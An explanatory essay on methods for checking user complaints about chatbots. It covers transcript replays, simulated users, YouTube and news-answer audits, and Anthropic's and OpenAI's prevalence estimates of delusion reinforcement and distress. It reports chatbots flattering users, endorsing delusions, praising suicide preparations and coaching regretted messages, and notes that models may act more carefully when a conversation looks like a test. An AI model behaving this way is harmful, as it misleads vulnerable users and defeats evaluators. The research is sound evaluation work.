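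The size of the increase is uncertain, partly because the self-harm windows came from only six people. Many windows also had fewer than 350 messages before them. The researchers left those out of the longer test but kept them in the 30.0% baseline, so part of the rise could reflect a difference between long and short conversations. For delusional behaviour and discouraging violence, they also ran a version with the same windows throughout, but the paper lists no such check for self-harm.

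Outsiders will find this result hard to verify. The researchers did not release the long histories because they could not reliably remove identifying details from them. The short windows are available under Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026), but only for non-commercial research, which may prevent a company from using them to test a product before release.

### Why the same model looks milder the second time

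GPT-4o wrote most of the replies in the original windows. When the researchers ran GPT-4o on those windows again, the share of replies with delusional behaviour fell from 86.2% to 50.3%. The rate would probably have fallen even if the model had not changed, because the researchers had chosen the windows for their harmful replies. OpenAI could still cite such a result as evidence that users had exaggerated or that the transcripts were unusual.

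Suppose a chatbot endorses a delusion in half of its replies, at random, and researchers have 1,000 windows with ten replies each. By chance, about 55 of those windows will contain eight or more endorsements. If the researchers select these 55, they will find endorsements in about 82% of the replies. If they then replay the same windows, the rate will fall to about 50%, even though the chatbot has not changed. Statisticians call this drop regression to the mean.

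In this example, a user whose log contains eight endorsements out of ten is telling the truth, and the replay confirms that the chatbot often behaves this way. The replay's lower figure shows only that the user's window was worse than average for that chatbot.

In real logs, some windows are worse than others partly by chance and partly because of what the conversation contains. A user who insists on a delusion, or a history full of earlier endorsements, makes another endorsement more likely each time. The 50.3% is therefore roughly how often one version of GPT-4o behaves this way in conversations that had already gone badly, not its rate in ordinary use.

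The selection also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour was 15.6%, which is 70.6 percentage points below the 86.2% in the original transcripts but only 34.7 points below the rerun of GPT-4o, so about half of the apparent improvement disappears. The second comparison is fairer because both models wrote new replies to windows that the researchers had already chosen. It may still not be entirely fair, since most of the history is in GPT-4o's style and a different model might not have written anything like it.

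Researchers could avoid much of this problem by choosing windows based on what the user wrote. For the nurse's complaint, they could replay every message in which someone asks whether to resign, regardless of how the chatbot answered at the time.

They would also need to replay the nurse's own conversation many times. Moore and colleagues collected one reply per item from each model, which is enough to estimate an average over hundreds of windows but not to draw a conclusion about one message. If 3 of 20 replays produced advice to resign, the advice she received would be uncommon but reproducible, with an estimated rate of 15% (95% confidence interval about 3% to 38%).

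### What a replay leaves out

Selection may not explain the whole difference between 86.2% and 50.3%, because the rerun did not recreate the original product. Moore and colleagues mention that system prompts, memory from other conversations and model versions may have differed. They used a GPT-4o snapshot from November 2024. ChatGPT ran a custom GPT-4o that had five major updates after its launch (Willison, 2025), so two users who correctly reported talking to GPT-4o could have had different models. The November 2024 snapshot also can't reproduce the flattery that came with the April 2025 update. Once a company retires a version completely, nobody outside the company can run the test on it again.

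Replacing names creates another difference, because the researchers' software sometimes inserted full names where they made no sense. One user in the published examples is looking forward to a family holiday on "a Angela Crane cruise", presumably because the software mistook the cruise line for a person. Such errors might lead a model to treat the conversation as a test and behave more carefully.

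Moore and colleagues conclude that their test may underestimate the problem in some real products, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* suggests that such tests could also overestimate it. The paper compared the same kinds of simulated conversation on ChatGPT's website and through the API, using models that OpenAI presents as equivalent. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the website did worse. A researcher therefore can't simply adjust an API result up or down to estimate what users experienced.

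Results can also change with the date of the test. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour through the API. When the researchers tested the same API model in October, it showed far more positive than negative behaviour. Anyone who reports a replay should therefore give the date, the exact model name, the system prompt, the memory settings and whether the test used the website or the API.

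### Simulated users

Another way to test a model is to have a second model play the user. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, in which a model called Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. Kimi K2 reads each reply before it writes the next message, so the test, unlike a replay, can show a conversation escalating or calming down because of what the chatbot wrote.

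The result depends heavily on the character the simulator plays. Tim Hua ran similar tests with his own characters for *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), and Claude 4 Sonnet did well, although it had done poorly on Spiral-Bench. Both results are correct, but a company could choose the character that makes its model look best. Simulated users also have no life outside the chat. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, one of them told GPT-5 that they were calling a crisis line, then that they were in an ambulance, then in hospital, apparently without a break in the conversation, and GPT-5 went along with it.

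Some researchers write the user's messages in advance. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses 16 structured scenarios of 12 turns each. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) began with 18 reported cases of serious harm, including suicides and a killing by police. For each case, GPT-5 summarised what the chatbot had done and what followed, then wrote five new scenarios for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income. This produced 2,160 scenarios, with user messages that grow more alarming from stage to stage. Four models answered those messages, and each model's replies stayed in the conversation.

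The three designs differ in what the tested model reads and in whether the user can react to it:

| | User's messages | Earlier chatbot replies | User reacts to the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DelusionEval | Written by real users | From the original transcript | No |
| Spiral-Bench | Written by Kimi K2 during the test | From the tested model | Yes |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Written by GPT-5 in advance | From the tested model | No |

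Messages written in advance make it possible to compare groups of users, which isn't possible with 18 real logs. In this study, the odds of a helpful reply were 23.5% lower for elderly users than for other adults, although the choice of model, the kind of harm and the stage of the crisis mattered far more than who the user was. But because the messages are fixed, the user gets worse whatever the chatbot does. In one scenario, a young girl called Mia calls the chatbot her secret best friend and thanks it for remembering her puppy's name "yesterday", though the tested model had no earlier conversation with her. Even if it urged her to talk to her mother in every reply, she would still end up threatening to smash her iPad if the chatbot didn't come back.

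The judge, GPT-5-mini, rated 37% of replies as making the situation worse and 53% as improving it. It was given the scenario and its expected outcome, but not the earlier conversation. This informed it about the danger but also gave it hindsight that the tested model lacked. In one suicide scenario, a user describes setting up automatic bill payments and leaving the deed to the house in a folder for a niece. Google's Gemma called this practical and brave. The judge, which had been told what the preparations were for, marked the reply as harmful, whereas Gemma had to infer their purpose from the conversation.

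GPT-5 did best, with an average of 86.7% helpful replies, against 25.8% for Euryale, a model that people use for role-play. Part of this lead may come from the test's design, because GPT-5 also wrote the scenarios and the users' messages, and a smaller model from the same family graded the replies. The 61-point gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it, but the researchers could check by having people grade a sample of replies without knowing which model wrote them.

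## Checking accounts of what people were shown or could not find

The tenant's log shows that the chatbot left out the free appeal, but not whether it mentioned the appeal to other tenants who asked. Users see only what a system gives them, so when they say it hid something, they are partly guessing what it showed other people.

To check such an account, researchers need a comparison, which they can make in three ways. They can collect donated screens or feeds from many users. They can run test accounts, also called sock puppets, in which a program follows a script. Or they can ask a system the same question many times. Donated feeds show what real people received, but the donors differ from one another in many ways. Test accounts can differ in a single respect, such as location, but their scripted histories don't quite match any real user's.

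### Videos that volunteers regretted

The fullest example concerns YouTube's recommendations and predates ChatGPT. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) followed a campaign that collected people's stories about the site. One parent wrote that a 10-year-old girl had looked for dance videos, come across videos promoting extreme dieting and begun to restrict what she ate and drank. It is unclear from the story whether YouTube recommended those videos or the girl searched for them.

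Mozilla then built a browser extension, RegretsReporter, to answer this question for new cases. When volunteers reported a video they regretted watching, the extension recorded whether they had reached it through a recommendation, a search or a link. If they agreed, it also sent up to five of the YouTube pages they had just visited. The extension also counted how many videos each volunteer watched, including volunteers who never reported anything, so Mozilla could calculate rates that can't be calculated from a complaints register. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people installed the extension, and 1,662 of them sent 3,362 reports.

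Recommended videos made up 71% of the reports. This alone is weak evidence against the recommendations, because YouTube has said they drive at least 70% of viewing time. Reporting rates are more informative: volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, compared with 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. Some of that gap may arise because people who search for a video already know they want it.

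In 43.3% of the cases with a record of earlier pages, the regretted recommendation was unrelated to what the volunteer had just watched. One person went from an Art Garfunkel music video to a video accusing a Trump debate moderator of bias. But the record covered at most five hours, and YouTube may have drawn on months of viewing. Mozilla acknowledges that it could not establish why YouTube recommended any particular video.

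Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. Research assistants reviewed a third of the reports against YouTube's own rules, and from their answers Mozilla estimated that 12.2% of the reported videos should not have been on the site or should not have been recommended. The other volunteers did regret the videos they reported, but their reports don't show that YouTube broke its rules.

YouTube told Fortune (*YouTube video recommendations stir regrets, Mozilla finds*, 2021) that "borderline" content from recommendations made up well under 1% of viewing. Mozilla's higher rate, 13.9 in 10,000, is 0.14%, which is consistent with YouTube's claim. The two figures also count different things, and neither side could check the other's. YouTube had not published its definition of borderline content, and according to Tubefilter (2021), it said it had been unable to review Mozilla's data or its definition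 of "regrettable".

The rates also depend on who volunteered and how Mozilla counted. People who install a tool called RegretsReporter probably have more complaints about YouTube than most users. Mozilla stopped counting a volunteer's viewing after 56 days without a report, which raises the rates by excluding videos that people watched without complaint. This exclusion should distort the comparison between recommendations and searches much less.

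### Whether YouTube's buttons work

YouTube offers several controls for rejecting recommendations, and in 2022 Mozilla studied both what people thought of these controls and what effect the controls had. Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’* surveyed 2,757 people who had downloaded the extension. Of those who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3% felt that their recommendations had not changed at all, 27.6% felt that they had, and 23.0% had mixed experiences. Some in the mixed group said that unwanted videos went away but gradually returned. Others said that when they blocked a channel, YouTube recommended nearly identical videos from other channels.

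In the accompanying experiment, described in Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned 22,722 participants to six groups. It added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube for five of them. In four of those groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, such as a dislike. In the fifth, the control group, it sent no signal. Control participants still used the button to pick out videos they didn't want, so the five groups differed only in the signal YouTube received.

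The extension logged about 568 million recommendations over almost seven months. Mozilla called a recommendation bad if it resembled a video the participant had already rejected. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs of videos for similarity, and a machine learning model estimated the rest. The table combines the rates in Tubefilter (2022) with the reductions in Mozilla's *Does this button work?*. Both the rates and the reductions come from the assistants' judgements.

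| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations | Reduction compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 39% | |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

Mozilla defines the 39% as a share of video pairs, not of participants as Tubefilter describes it. The important result is the differences between the groups. The 39% is not the rate an ordinary user would experience, because the assistants mostly judged pairs that Mozilla had selected with the help of its model.

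The experiment supports a weaker claim than Mozilla's conclusion that people who feel the controls change nothing are right. Every button had some effect, but nobody could notice a drop in bad recommendations from 39 to 35 in a hundred without knowing what YouTube would otherwise have recommended. The complaint about similar videos from other channels fits the results well, since even the most effective button left more than half of the bad recommendations in place.

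However, the experiment can't confirm any individual's answer, because Mozilla invited people to take the survey when they downloaded the extension, and their answers described experiences from before it logged anything. The design would have been stronger if Mozilla had asked participants at the end whether their recommendations had changed, then compared each answer with that person's log. If many people in the control group had reported an improvement, that would have shown how easily users imagine having control.

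YouTube objected to the definition of a bad recommendation. Its spokesperson, Elena Hernandez, told Gizmodo that the controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers, and that Mozilla had ignored how YouTube's systems work. The first point is reasonable, since someone who rejects one video about a politician may still want others, and Mozilla itself says it is not clear that one rejection should suppress a whole topic. "Don't recommend channel" is also meant only to block a channel, so it would be fairer to test that button by counting how often the same channel came back. But the objection doesn't explain why "Not interested" and "Dislike" had so little effect even on videos that closely resembled the rejected one.

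Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but the volunteers may still differ from typical YouTube users. Researchers can reduce this problem by paying a panel, as the news organisation The Markup did for its Citizen Browser project. *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) describes the project's application, which periodically captured the Facebook feeds of more than 1,000 paid participants, who also gave details such as their age and political leanings. With a larger panel, The Markup found that very few news stories about the January 2021 Capitol riot reached both Trump and Biden voters. No panellist could have learned this from their own feed. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from Facebook's choices and how much from voters following different pages and having different friends.

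### News answers from AI assistants

YouTube can show two people the same video, but a chatbot usually writes a new answer for each person, so researchers have to judge the answers as well as count them. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC did this for news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

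They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The rate was 76% for Gemini, 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity, so without Gemini the overall rate would have been about 34%. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of all answers and 72% of Gemini's. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from a satirical radio segment as fact. It linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information in the answer.

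The journalists also found accuracy problems in 20% of the answers and missing context in 14%. Missing context is the closest match to the tenant's complaint, and only a reader who already knows the subject can spot it. The assistants gave users little warning that they might not be able to answer well, refusing only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions on local and national issues.

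These percentages depend heavily on the questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters also told the assistants to use their own journalism where possible, which few ordinary users would do and which may have caused some of the sourcing errors. The journalists were also judging how AI companies' products treated the work of their own employers, the broadcasters, who want more control over that work.

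The results describe products that have since changed. In the BBC's own sample, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one.

The EBU took its 30 questions from ones that audiences had asked, but it generated the answers itself and collected no accounts from users. Other collections, such as the ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues gathered and the share links that Yan and colleagues found, contain answers that people received, but those people did not supply the conversations as evidence that something was missing. Of the studies described here, only RegretsReporter attached a person's complaint to a record of the same event. Doing this for AI answers would mean collecting the complaint and the original answer together, then finding out what other users get when they ask the same thing.

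### Testing a missing source with 100 questions

Suppose the tenant complains that the chatbot never linked to the city's page about the free appeal. His neighbour, who has a paid account, asked a similar question and got the link. The tenant suspects that people with free accounts get worse information.

A researcher first checks that the page existed when the tenant asked about it, then takes the exact question from the tenant's log. If the tenant asked in a new chat, this test needs no earlier conversation, unlike a replay. The researcher sets up five free and five paid accounts with memory switched off and asks the question ten times from each, always in a new chat, which gives 50 answers per account type. Using several accounts guards against mistaking a quirk of one account for an effect of the plan. The researcher asks from the same location each time and alternates between free and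 paid accounts in case the company updates the product partway through.

Suppose the link appears in 12 of the 50 free answers (24%) and 31 of the 50 paid answers (62%). The difference is 38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 56 points if the answers are independent. This supports the tenant's suspicion that the two account types differ. It also shows that his experience was common, since about three in four free answers lacked the link. The test doesn't show why the accounts differ. The cause might be a smaller model or fewer web searches.

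A smaller difference would be harder to interpret. If the link appeared in 15 free answers and 20 paid ones, the interval for the difference would run from about −9 to 29 points, so there might be no real difference. Reliably detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 40% takes about 350 answers per account type.

The researcher should also count answers that describe the appeal without linking to the page. Such an answer would be recorded as missing the source, even though it would have been enough for the tenant to meet his deadline.

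### Researcher access under Article 40

Asking a system the same question repeatedly shows how it tends to answer, but not what it told the people who used it. Usually only the company has that record. In 2022 YouTube said it had expanded data access through its own researcher programme, according to The Hill's *Dislike button has little impact on YouTube recommendations*. The company decides what to share through such a programme and can change its mind.

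Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply to a national regulator for data that very large online platforms and search engines do not publish. It covers services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a request. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. A separate provision covers data that are already public, such as posts and view counts, and is also open to non-profit groups outside universities. Detailed rules for requesting unpublished data took effect in October 2025.

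The law has no category for chatbots. It defines a platform as a service that spreads users' information to the public, which poorly describes a private reply to one person. AI answers inside a designated search engine, such as Google Search, are much more likely to be covered. The status of ChatGPT's web search is less clear. OpenAI reported that the feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold, but the duty applies only to designated services. Designating the search feature also wouldn't necessarily give access to conversations like the nurse's, which involved no search.

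Article 40 also limits access to unpublished data to research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights, and on what companies do about them. A researcher could probably justify asking how often AI answers about voting omit the registration deadline. A request for data on answers about one city's housing appeal would be harder to justify, unless it were part of a wider study of how such answers affect people's access to their legal rights.

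## Estimating how common the behaviour is

Researchers can't calculate a rate from the Human Line Project's almost 300 cases without a total to divide them by. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published estimates from their own records, but Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted users and messages.

### Messages, conversations and users

Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations with a chatbot in a week, and each conversation contains 20 replies. Five of these people, including the surveyor, each have two conversations in which the chatbot endorses a delusion ten times.

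| Counted per | Cases | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Conversation | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Reply | 100 | 200,000 | 0.05% |

All three rates are correct, although the first is ten times the last. A regulator who wants to know how many people encountered the behaviour needs the rate per user. An engineer comparing two versions of the model may prefer the rate per reply. A company can also choose the rate per reply to make the behaviour look rarer, so a percentage is of little use unless its unit is stated.

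### How Anthropic classified 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for what they call disempowerment in a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, or leads them to judgements or actions that don't fit their own values.

A chat rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a risk even if the doctor never misuses it, because the patient depends on the doctor's knowledge. They distinguished three kinds. Reality distortion potential means the conversation could give the user false beliefs, as when a chatbot confirms that the surveyor's vans are watching him. Value judgement distortion potential arises when users leave moral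 judgements to the AI, and action distortion potential arises when they hand over decisions or actions that depend on their values. The nurse's conversation would have action distortion potential if she let the chatbot decide whether she should resign and sent the letter it wrote.

The analysis had four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.
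2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation from none to severe for the three kinds of potential. It also rated four factors that might increase the risk, such as the user's vulnerability or attachment to the AI. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it looked for signs that the distortion had become actual.
3. Opus wrote a short description of the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
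4. Software grouped similar descriptions into clusters, and a language model summarised each cluster.

Nobody at Anthropic read the sampled conversations, which protected users' privacy but also meant that nobody checked the labels on that sample.

### Potential and actual distortion

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% (about 720), and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). No actual value judgement distortion was found.

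Opus looked for actual distortion in the severe cases and in the much more numerous moderate ones. Dividing 0.048 by 0.076 therefore doesn't show that nearly two-thirds of the severe cases led to a real change in belief. The paper's summaries of reality distortion draw on 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential. If those are all the conversations that Opus found, about one in ten showed signs of actual distortion.

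The rates also varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% on health and less than 1% on software development. Software made up around 40% of all use, which lowered the overall rate. The 8% is about a hundred times the 0.076%, partly because of the topic and partly because it includes moderate cases and all three kinds of potential.

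Opus identified actual distortions from what users wrote later in the same conversation. In one cluster of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, often to a partner or relative, and many of them regretted it. Phrases in the summary such as "it wasn't me" can't serve as testimony, because the software generated illustrative quotations instead of copying users' exact words.

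Regret is also a poor sign of false belief. In a second cluster of about 50 cases, people had adopted conspiracy theories or similar beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most still held the belief, so they did not regret what they had done. Sharma and colleagues think their estimated rates of actual distortion are probably too low, because chat records also miss regret that users never express there.

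### Approval ratings and a rising trend

The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and so did those with signs of actual reality distortion, probably because users believed that Claude had helped them see the truth. The share was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values. The nurse might have given the advice to resign a thumbs-up when she received it and a thumbs-down after she had lost her job. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they don't show which reply a user liked or whether the user would have preferred a more cautious one.

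Among rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase was spread over several months. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics.

The trend may partly reflect who gives feedback. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 30 have worrying potential and another 400 are complaints about failed tasks. If a better model halves those complaints and nothing else changes, the worrying share rises from 3% to 3.75% (30 in 800). More vulnerable users may also have started giving feedback, or existing users may have become more willing to discuss their problems. A random sample of conversations from each month would not have depended on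 who gives feedback, but Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency or strong emotional attachment. The table gives the estimated rates.

| | Users active in a given week | Messages |
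|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% show possible signs of an emergency | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% show explicit signs of possible planning or intent | 0.05% contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% show potentially heightened levels | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures are based on different definitions. The share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, while the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. The share of users who show any sign of suicidal thinking is therefore probably higher than 0.15%.

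A weekly rate also can't be read as a yearly one. If the same people show signs of psychosis or mania every week, 0.07% of users are affected over the year. If completely different people show them each week and the user base stays constant, the figure is 52 × 0.07%, or about 3.6%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't indicate which is closer to the truth.

OpenAI calls the numbers an initial analysis that may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. It also notes that some users fall into more than one group. Gizmodo's *OpenAI data shows hundreds of thousands of users display signs of mental health challenges* added the three groups together to get nearly three million people. With 800 million weekly users, that is the maximum, because it assumes that no user falls into more than one group. If the groups overlapped completely, the total would be 1.2 million.

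*AI in Psychotherapy*, a journal article, gives two counts that are ten times too high. It starts from 2.4 billion messages and concludes that 2.4 million of them show signs of psychosis or mania, but at a rate of 0.01%, the correct number is 240,000. Its figure of 12 million messages with signs of suicidal thinking should be 1.2 million.

The estimates don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse or how often it replied badly. OpenAI reported that after an update, 65% to 80% fewer replies fell short of its standards, depending on the subject, but it gave no starting rate for ordinary use. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 30% to 10.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

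In OpenAI's tests, the new model met the company's standards in 92% of difficult mental health conversations, but OpenAI had deliberately chosen cases that its models handled badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the remaining 8% can't be used to estimate how many of the users who showed signs of psychosis or mania received substandard responses.

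Critics mainly objected that OpenAI was assessing itself. Futurism's *By the Numbers* cites Wired's point that the company relied on its own benchmarks. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who studied Allan Brooks's chats, had already warned that AI companies tend to publish analyses that reflect well on them, according to Santa Clara University. Robin Feldman, a law professor, gave OpenAI credit for sharing the statistics but doubted that on-screen warnings would help people at risk (Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*). OpenAI acknowledged that even a small percentage is a meaningful number of people. Eight months later, Mills Rodrigo still blamed the large technology companies' "intentional opacity" for much of what the public doesn't know.

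Figures from October 2026 don't update these estimates. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. These are test results rather than rates among users. According to OpenAI's first report on teenagers, covered in The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break. The article gives no rate of distress and doesn't specify whether the 2% refers to a day, a month or any time at all.

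### Why the companies' rates can't be compared

Anthropic's 0.048% for actual reality distortion looks similar to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania, but the two figures measure different things:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Conversation | User active in a given week |
| What counts | Signs that the conversation gave the user a false belief | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in the user |
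| Product | Claude.ai | ChatGPT |
| Who applied the labels | Anthropic's models, using published instructions | OpenAI's system, using definitions that the announcement only outlines |

Someone who describes a delusion to ChatGPT and gets a sensible reply counts in OpenAI's figure, but the same exchange with Claude would not count as a distortion in Anthropic's. A person with no sign of psychosis could count in Anthropic's figure if Claude wrongly convinced them that a colleague was in love with them.

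Converting a share of users into a share of conversations would not be simple either. Suppose every ChatGPT user has ten conversations a week. Then 0.07% of users would correspond to 0.007% of conversations if each affected user showed signs in one of the ten, and to 0.07% if they showed signs in all ten. Only OpenAI could work out where the true figure lies between these.

For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a medical centre in Tennessee. For 28 of these people (0.013%), clinicians had recorded chatbot use that made psychosis worse. The researchers describe this as converging with OpenAI's estimates, one of which is that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the first figure is a share of patients over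 more than three years and the second is a share of messages, so the first can't confirm the second.

The hospital figure is useful because clinicians had diagnosed the patients and two of the researchers read the notes by hand. Of the 28 patients, 17 were having their first psychotic episode. But the search could find only patients whose notes mentioned AI, so it missed anyone whose clinician never asked about chatbots or never recorded the answer. Bergson and colleagues describe the 0.013% as the rate among patients diagnosed with psychosis, but they divided by everyone receiving mental health care. Dividing by only the patients with that diagnosis would give a higher rate.

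### False alarms when cases are rare

Both companies used automated classifiers to find rare cases, so small error rates can have a large effect on the estimates. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other conversations that it leaves unflagged.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000,000 conversations contain the behaviour, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%:

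| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | about 1,000 | about 1,450 |
| Not flagged | 50 | about 998,500 | about 998,550 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, but there are so many harmless conversations that 69% of its flags are false alarms. Counting the flags would therefore give a rate of 0.145%, almost three times the true rate of 0.05%.

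Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two sources of flags, which are true cases that the classifier catches and harmless conversations that it gets wrong:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

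In the example, the unrounded flagged share is 0.0014495. The top of the fraction is 0.0014495 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.0004495, and the bottom is 0.9 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.899. Dividing them gives 0.0005, or 500 conversations in a million.

The correction works this well only because the example supplies the exact specificity. Researchers would calculate about 1,056 true cases if they assumed a specificity of 99.95%, and −56 if they assumed 99.85%. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains, the estimate turns negative whenever the flagged share is smaller than the assumed false-alarm rate.

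*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The formula also becomes unstable when a classifier does little better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026)).

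Measuring specificity precisely enough for rare cases takes a lot of labelling. If the classifier wrongly flagged ten of 10,000 conversations that people had labelled harmless, its estimated false-alarm rate would be 0.1%. But the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the corrected number of true cases could be anywhere from zero to almost 1,100.

Reading a sample of the flagged conversations is more efficient. In the example, about 31% of 300 randomly chosen flags would be genuine, with a margin of about five percentage points. This implies 375 to 525 genuine cases among the 1,450 flags. Dividing by the 90% sensitivity to allow for missed cases gives roughly 415 to 585 in total. Sensitivity is still hard to measure, since only about one in 20,000 unflagged conversations contains a missed case.

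Researchers must also measure the classifier's accuracy on the same unit as the rate they want to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, uses a sensitivity measured on patterns of failure to correct a rate per turn, so it presents the correction only as a rough illustration. In one batch the classifier flagged nothing, and no formula can recover the true rate from that result.

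Anthropic's study doesn't give the specificity of its classifier, so outsiders can't apply the correction. Only 110,233 conversations reached the second model. If it wrongly rated about 1% of them as severe for reality distortion, false alarms alone would produce the entire 0.076%. The validation can't rule this out, because a human labeller rated only 50 conversations, each on seven measures. Even if the classifier had made no false alarms in 50 harmless conversations, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. The sample contained fewer than 50 harmless conversations, because the researchers had deliberately included extra severe cases.

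Opus gave the same rating as the labeller 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is less informative, because a classifier that rates moderate cases as severe would also be within one level. The screening step introduces a smaller error in the other direction, since in a separate check it removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

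The flagged conversations were concentrated in personal topics, whereas random errors would be spread evenly across topics. This is some evidence that the classifier was detecting real cases. But emotional conversations may also be easier to misjudge than requests for code. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by asking users for permission to have people read a random sample of the severe cases.

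The problem is at least as serious for OpenAI's figure of one message in 10,000. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce that figure even if there were no true cases. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, but it doesn't report its system's sensitivity or specificity in the announcement, or whether the published rates include a correction.

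### Comparing reports without a user count

Researchers outside the companies may have only complaints. Drug-safety reviewers, who often don't know how many people took a drug, use the reporting odds ratio to check whether an unusually large share of the drug's reports are about a particular side effect.

Suppose a complaints register contains 2,000 reports about chatbots:

| | Reports about delusions | Other reports |
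|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 60 | 540 |
| All other chatbots | 40 | 1,360 |

reporting odds ratio = (60 ÷ 540) ÷ (40 ÷ 1,360) = 3.8

The odds that a report concerns delusions are 3.8 times as high for chatbot A as for the others, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 5.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that delusions were equally common in reports about A and reports about the others. A common rule in drug safety is to investigate when there are at least three reports and the whole interval is above 1.

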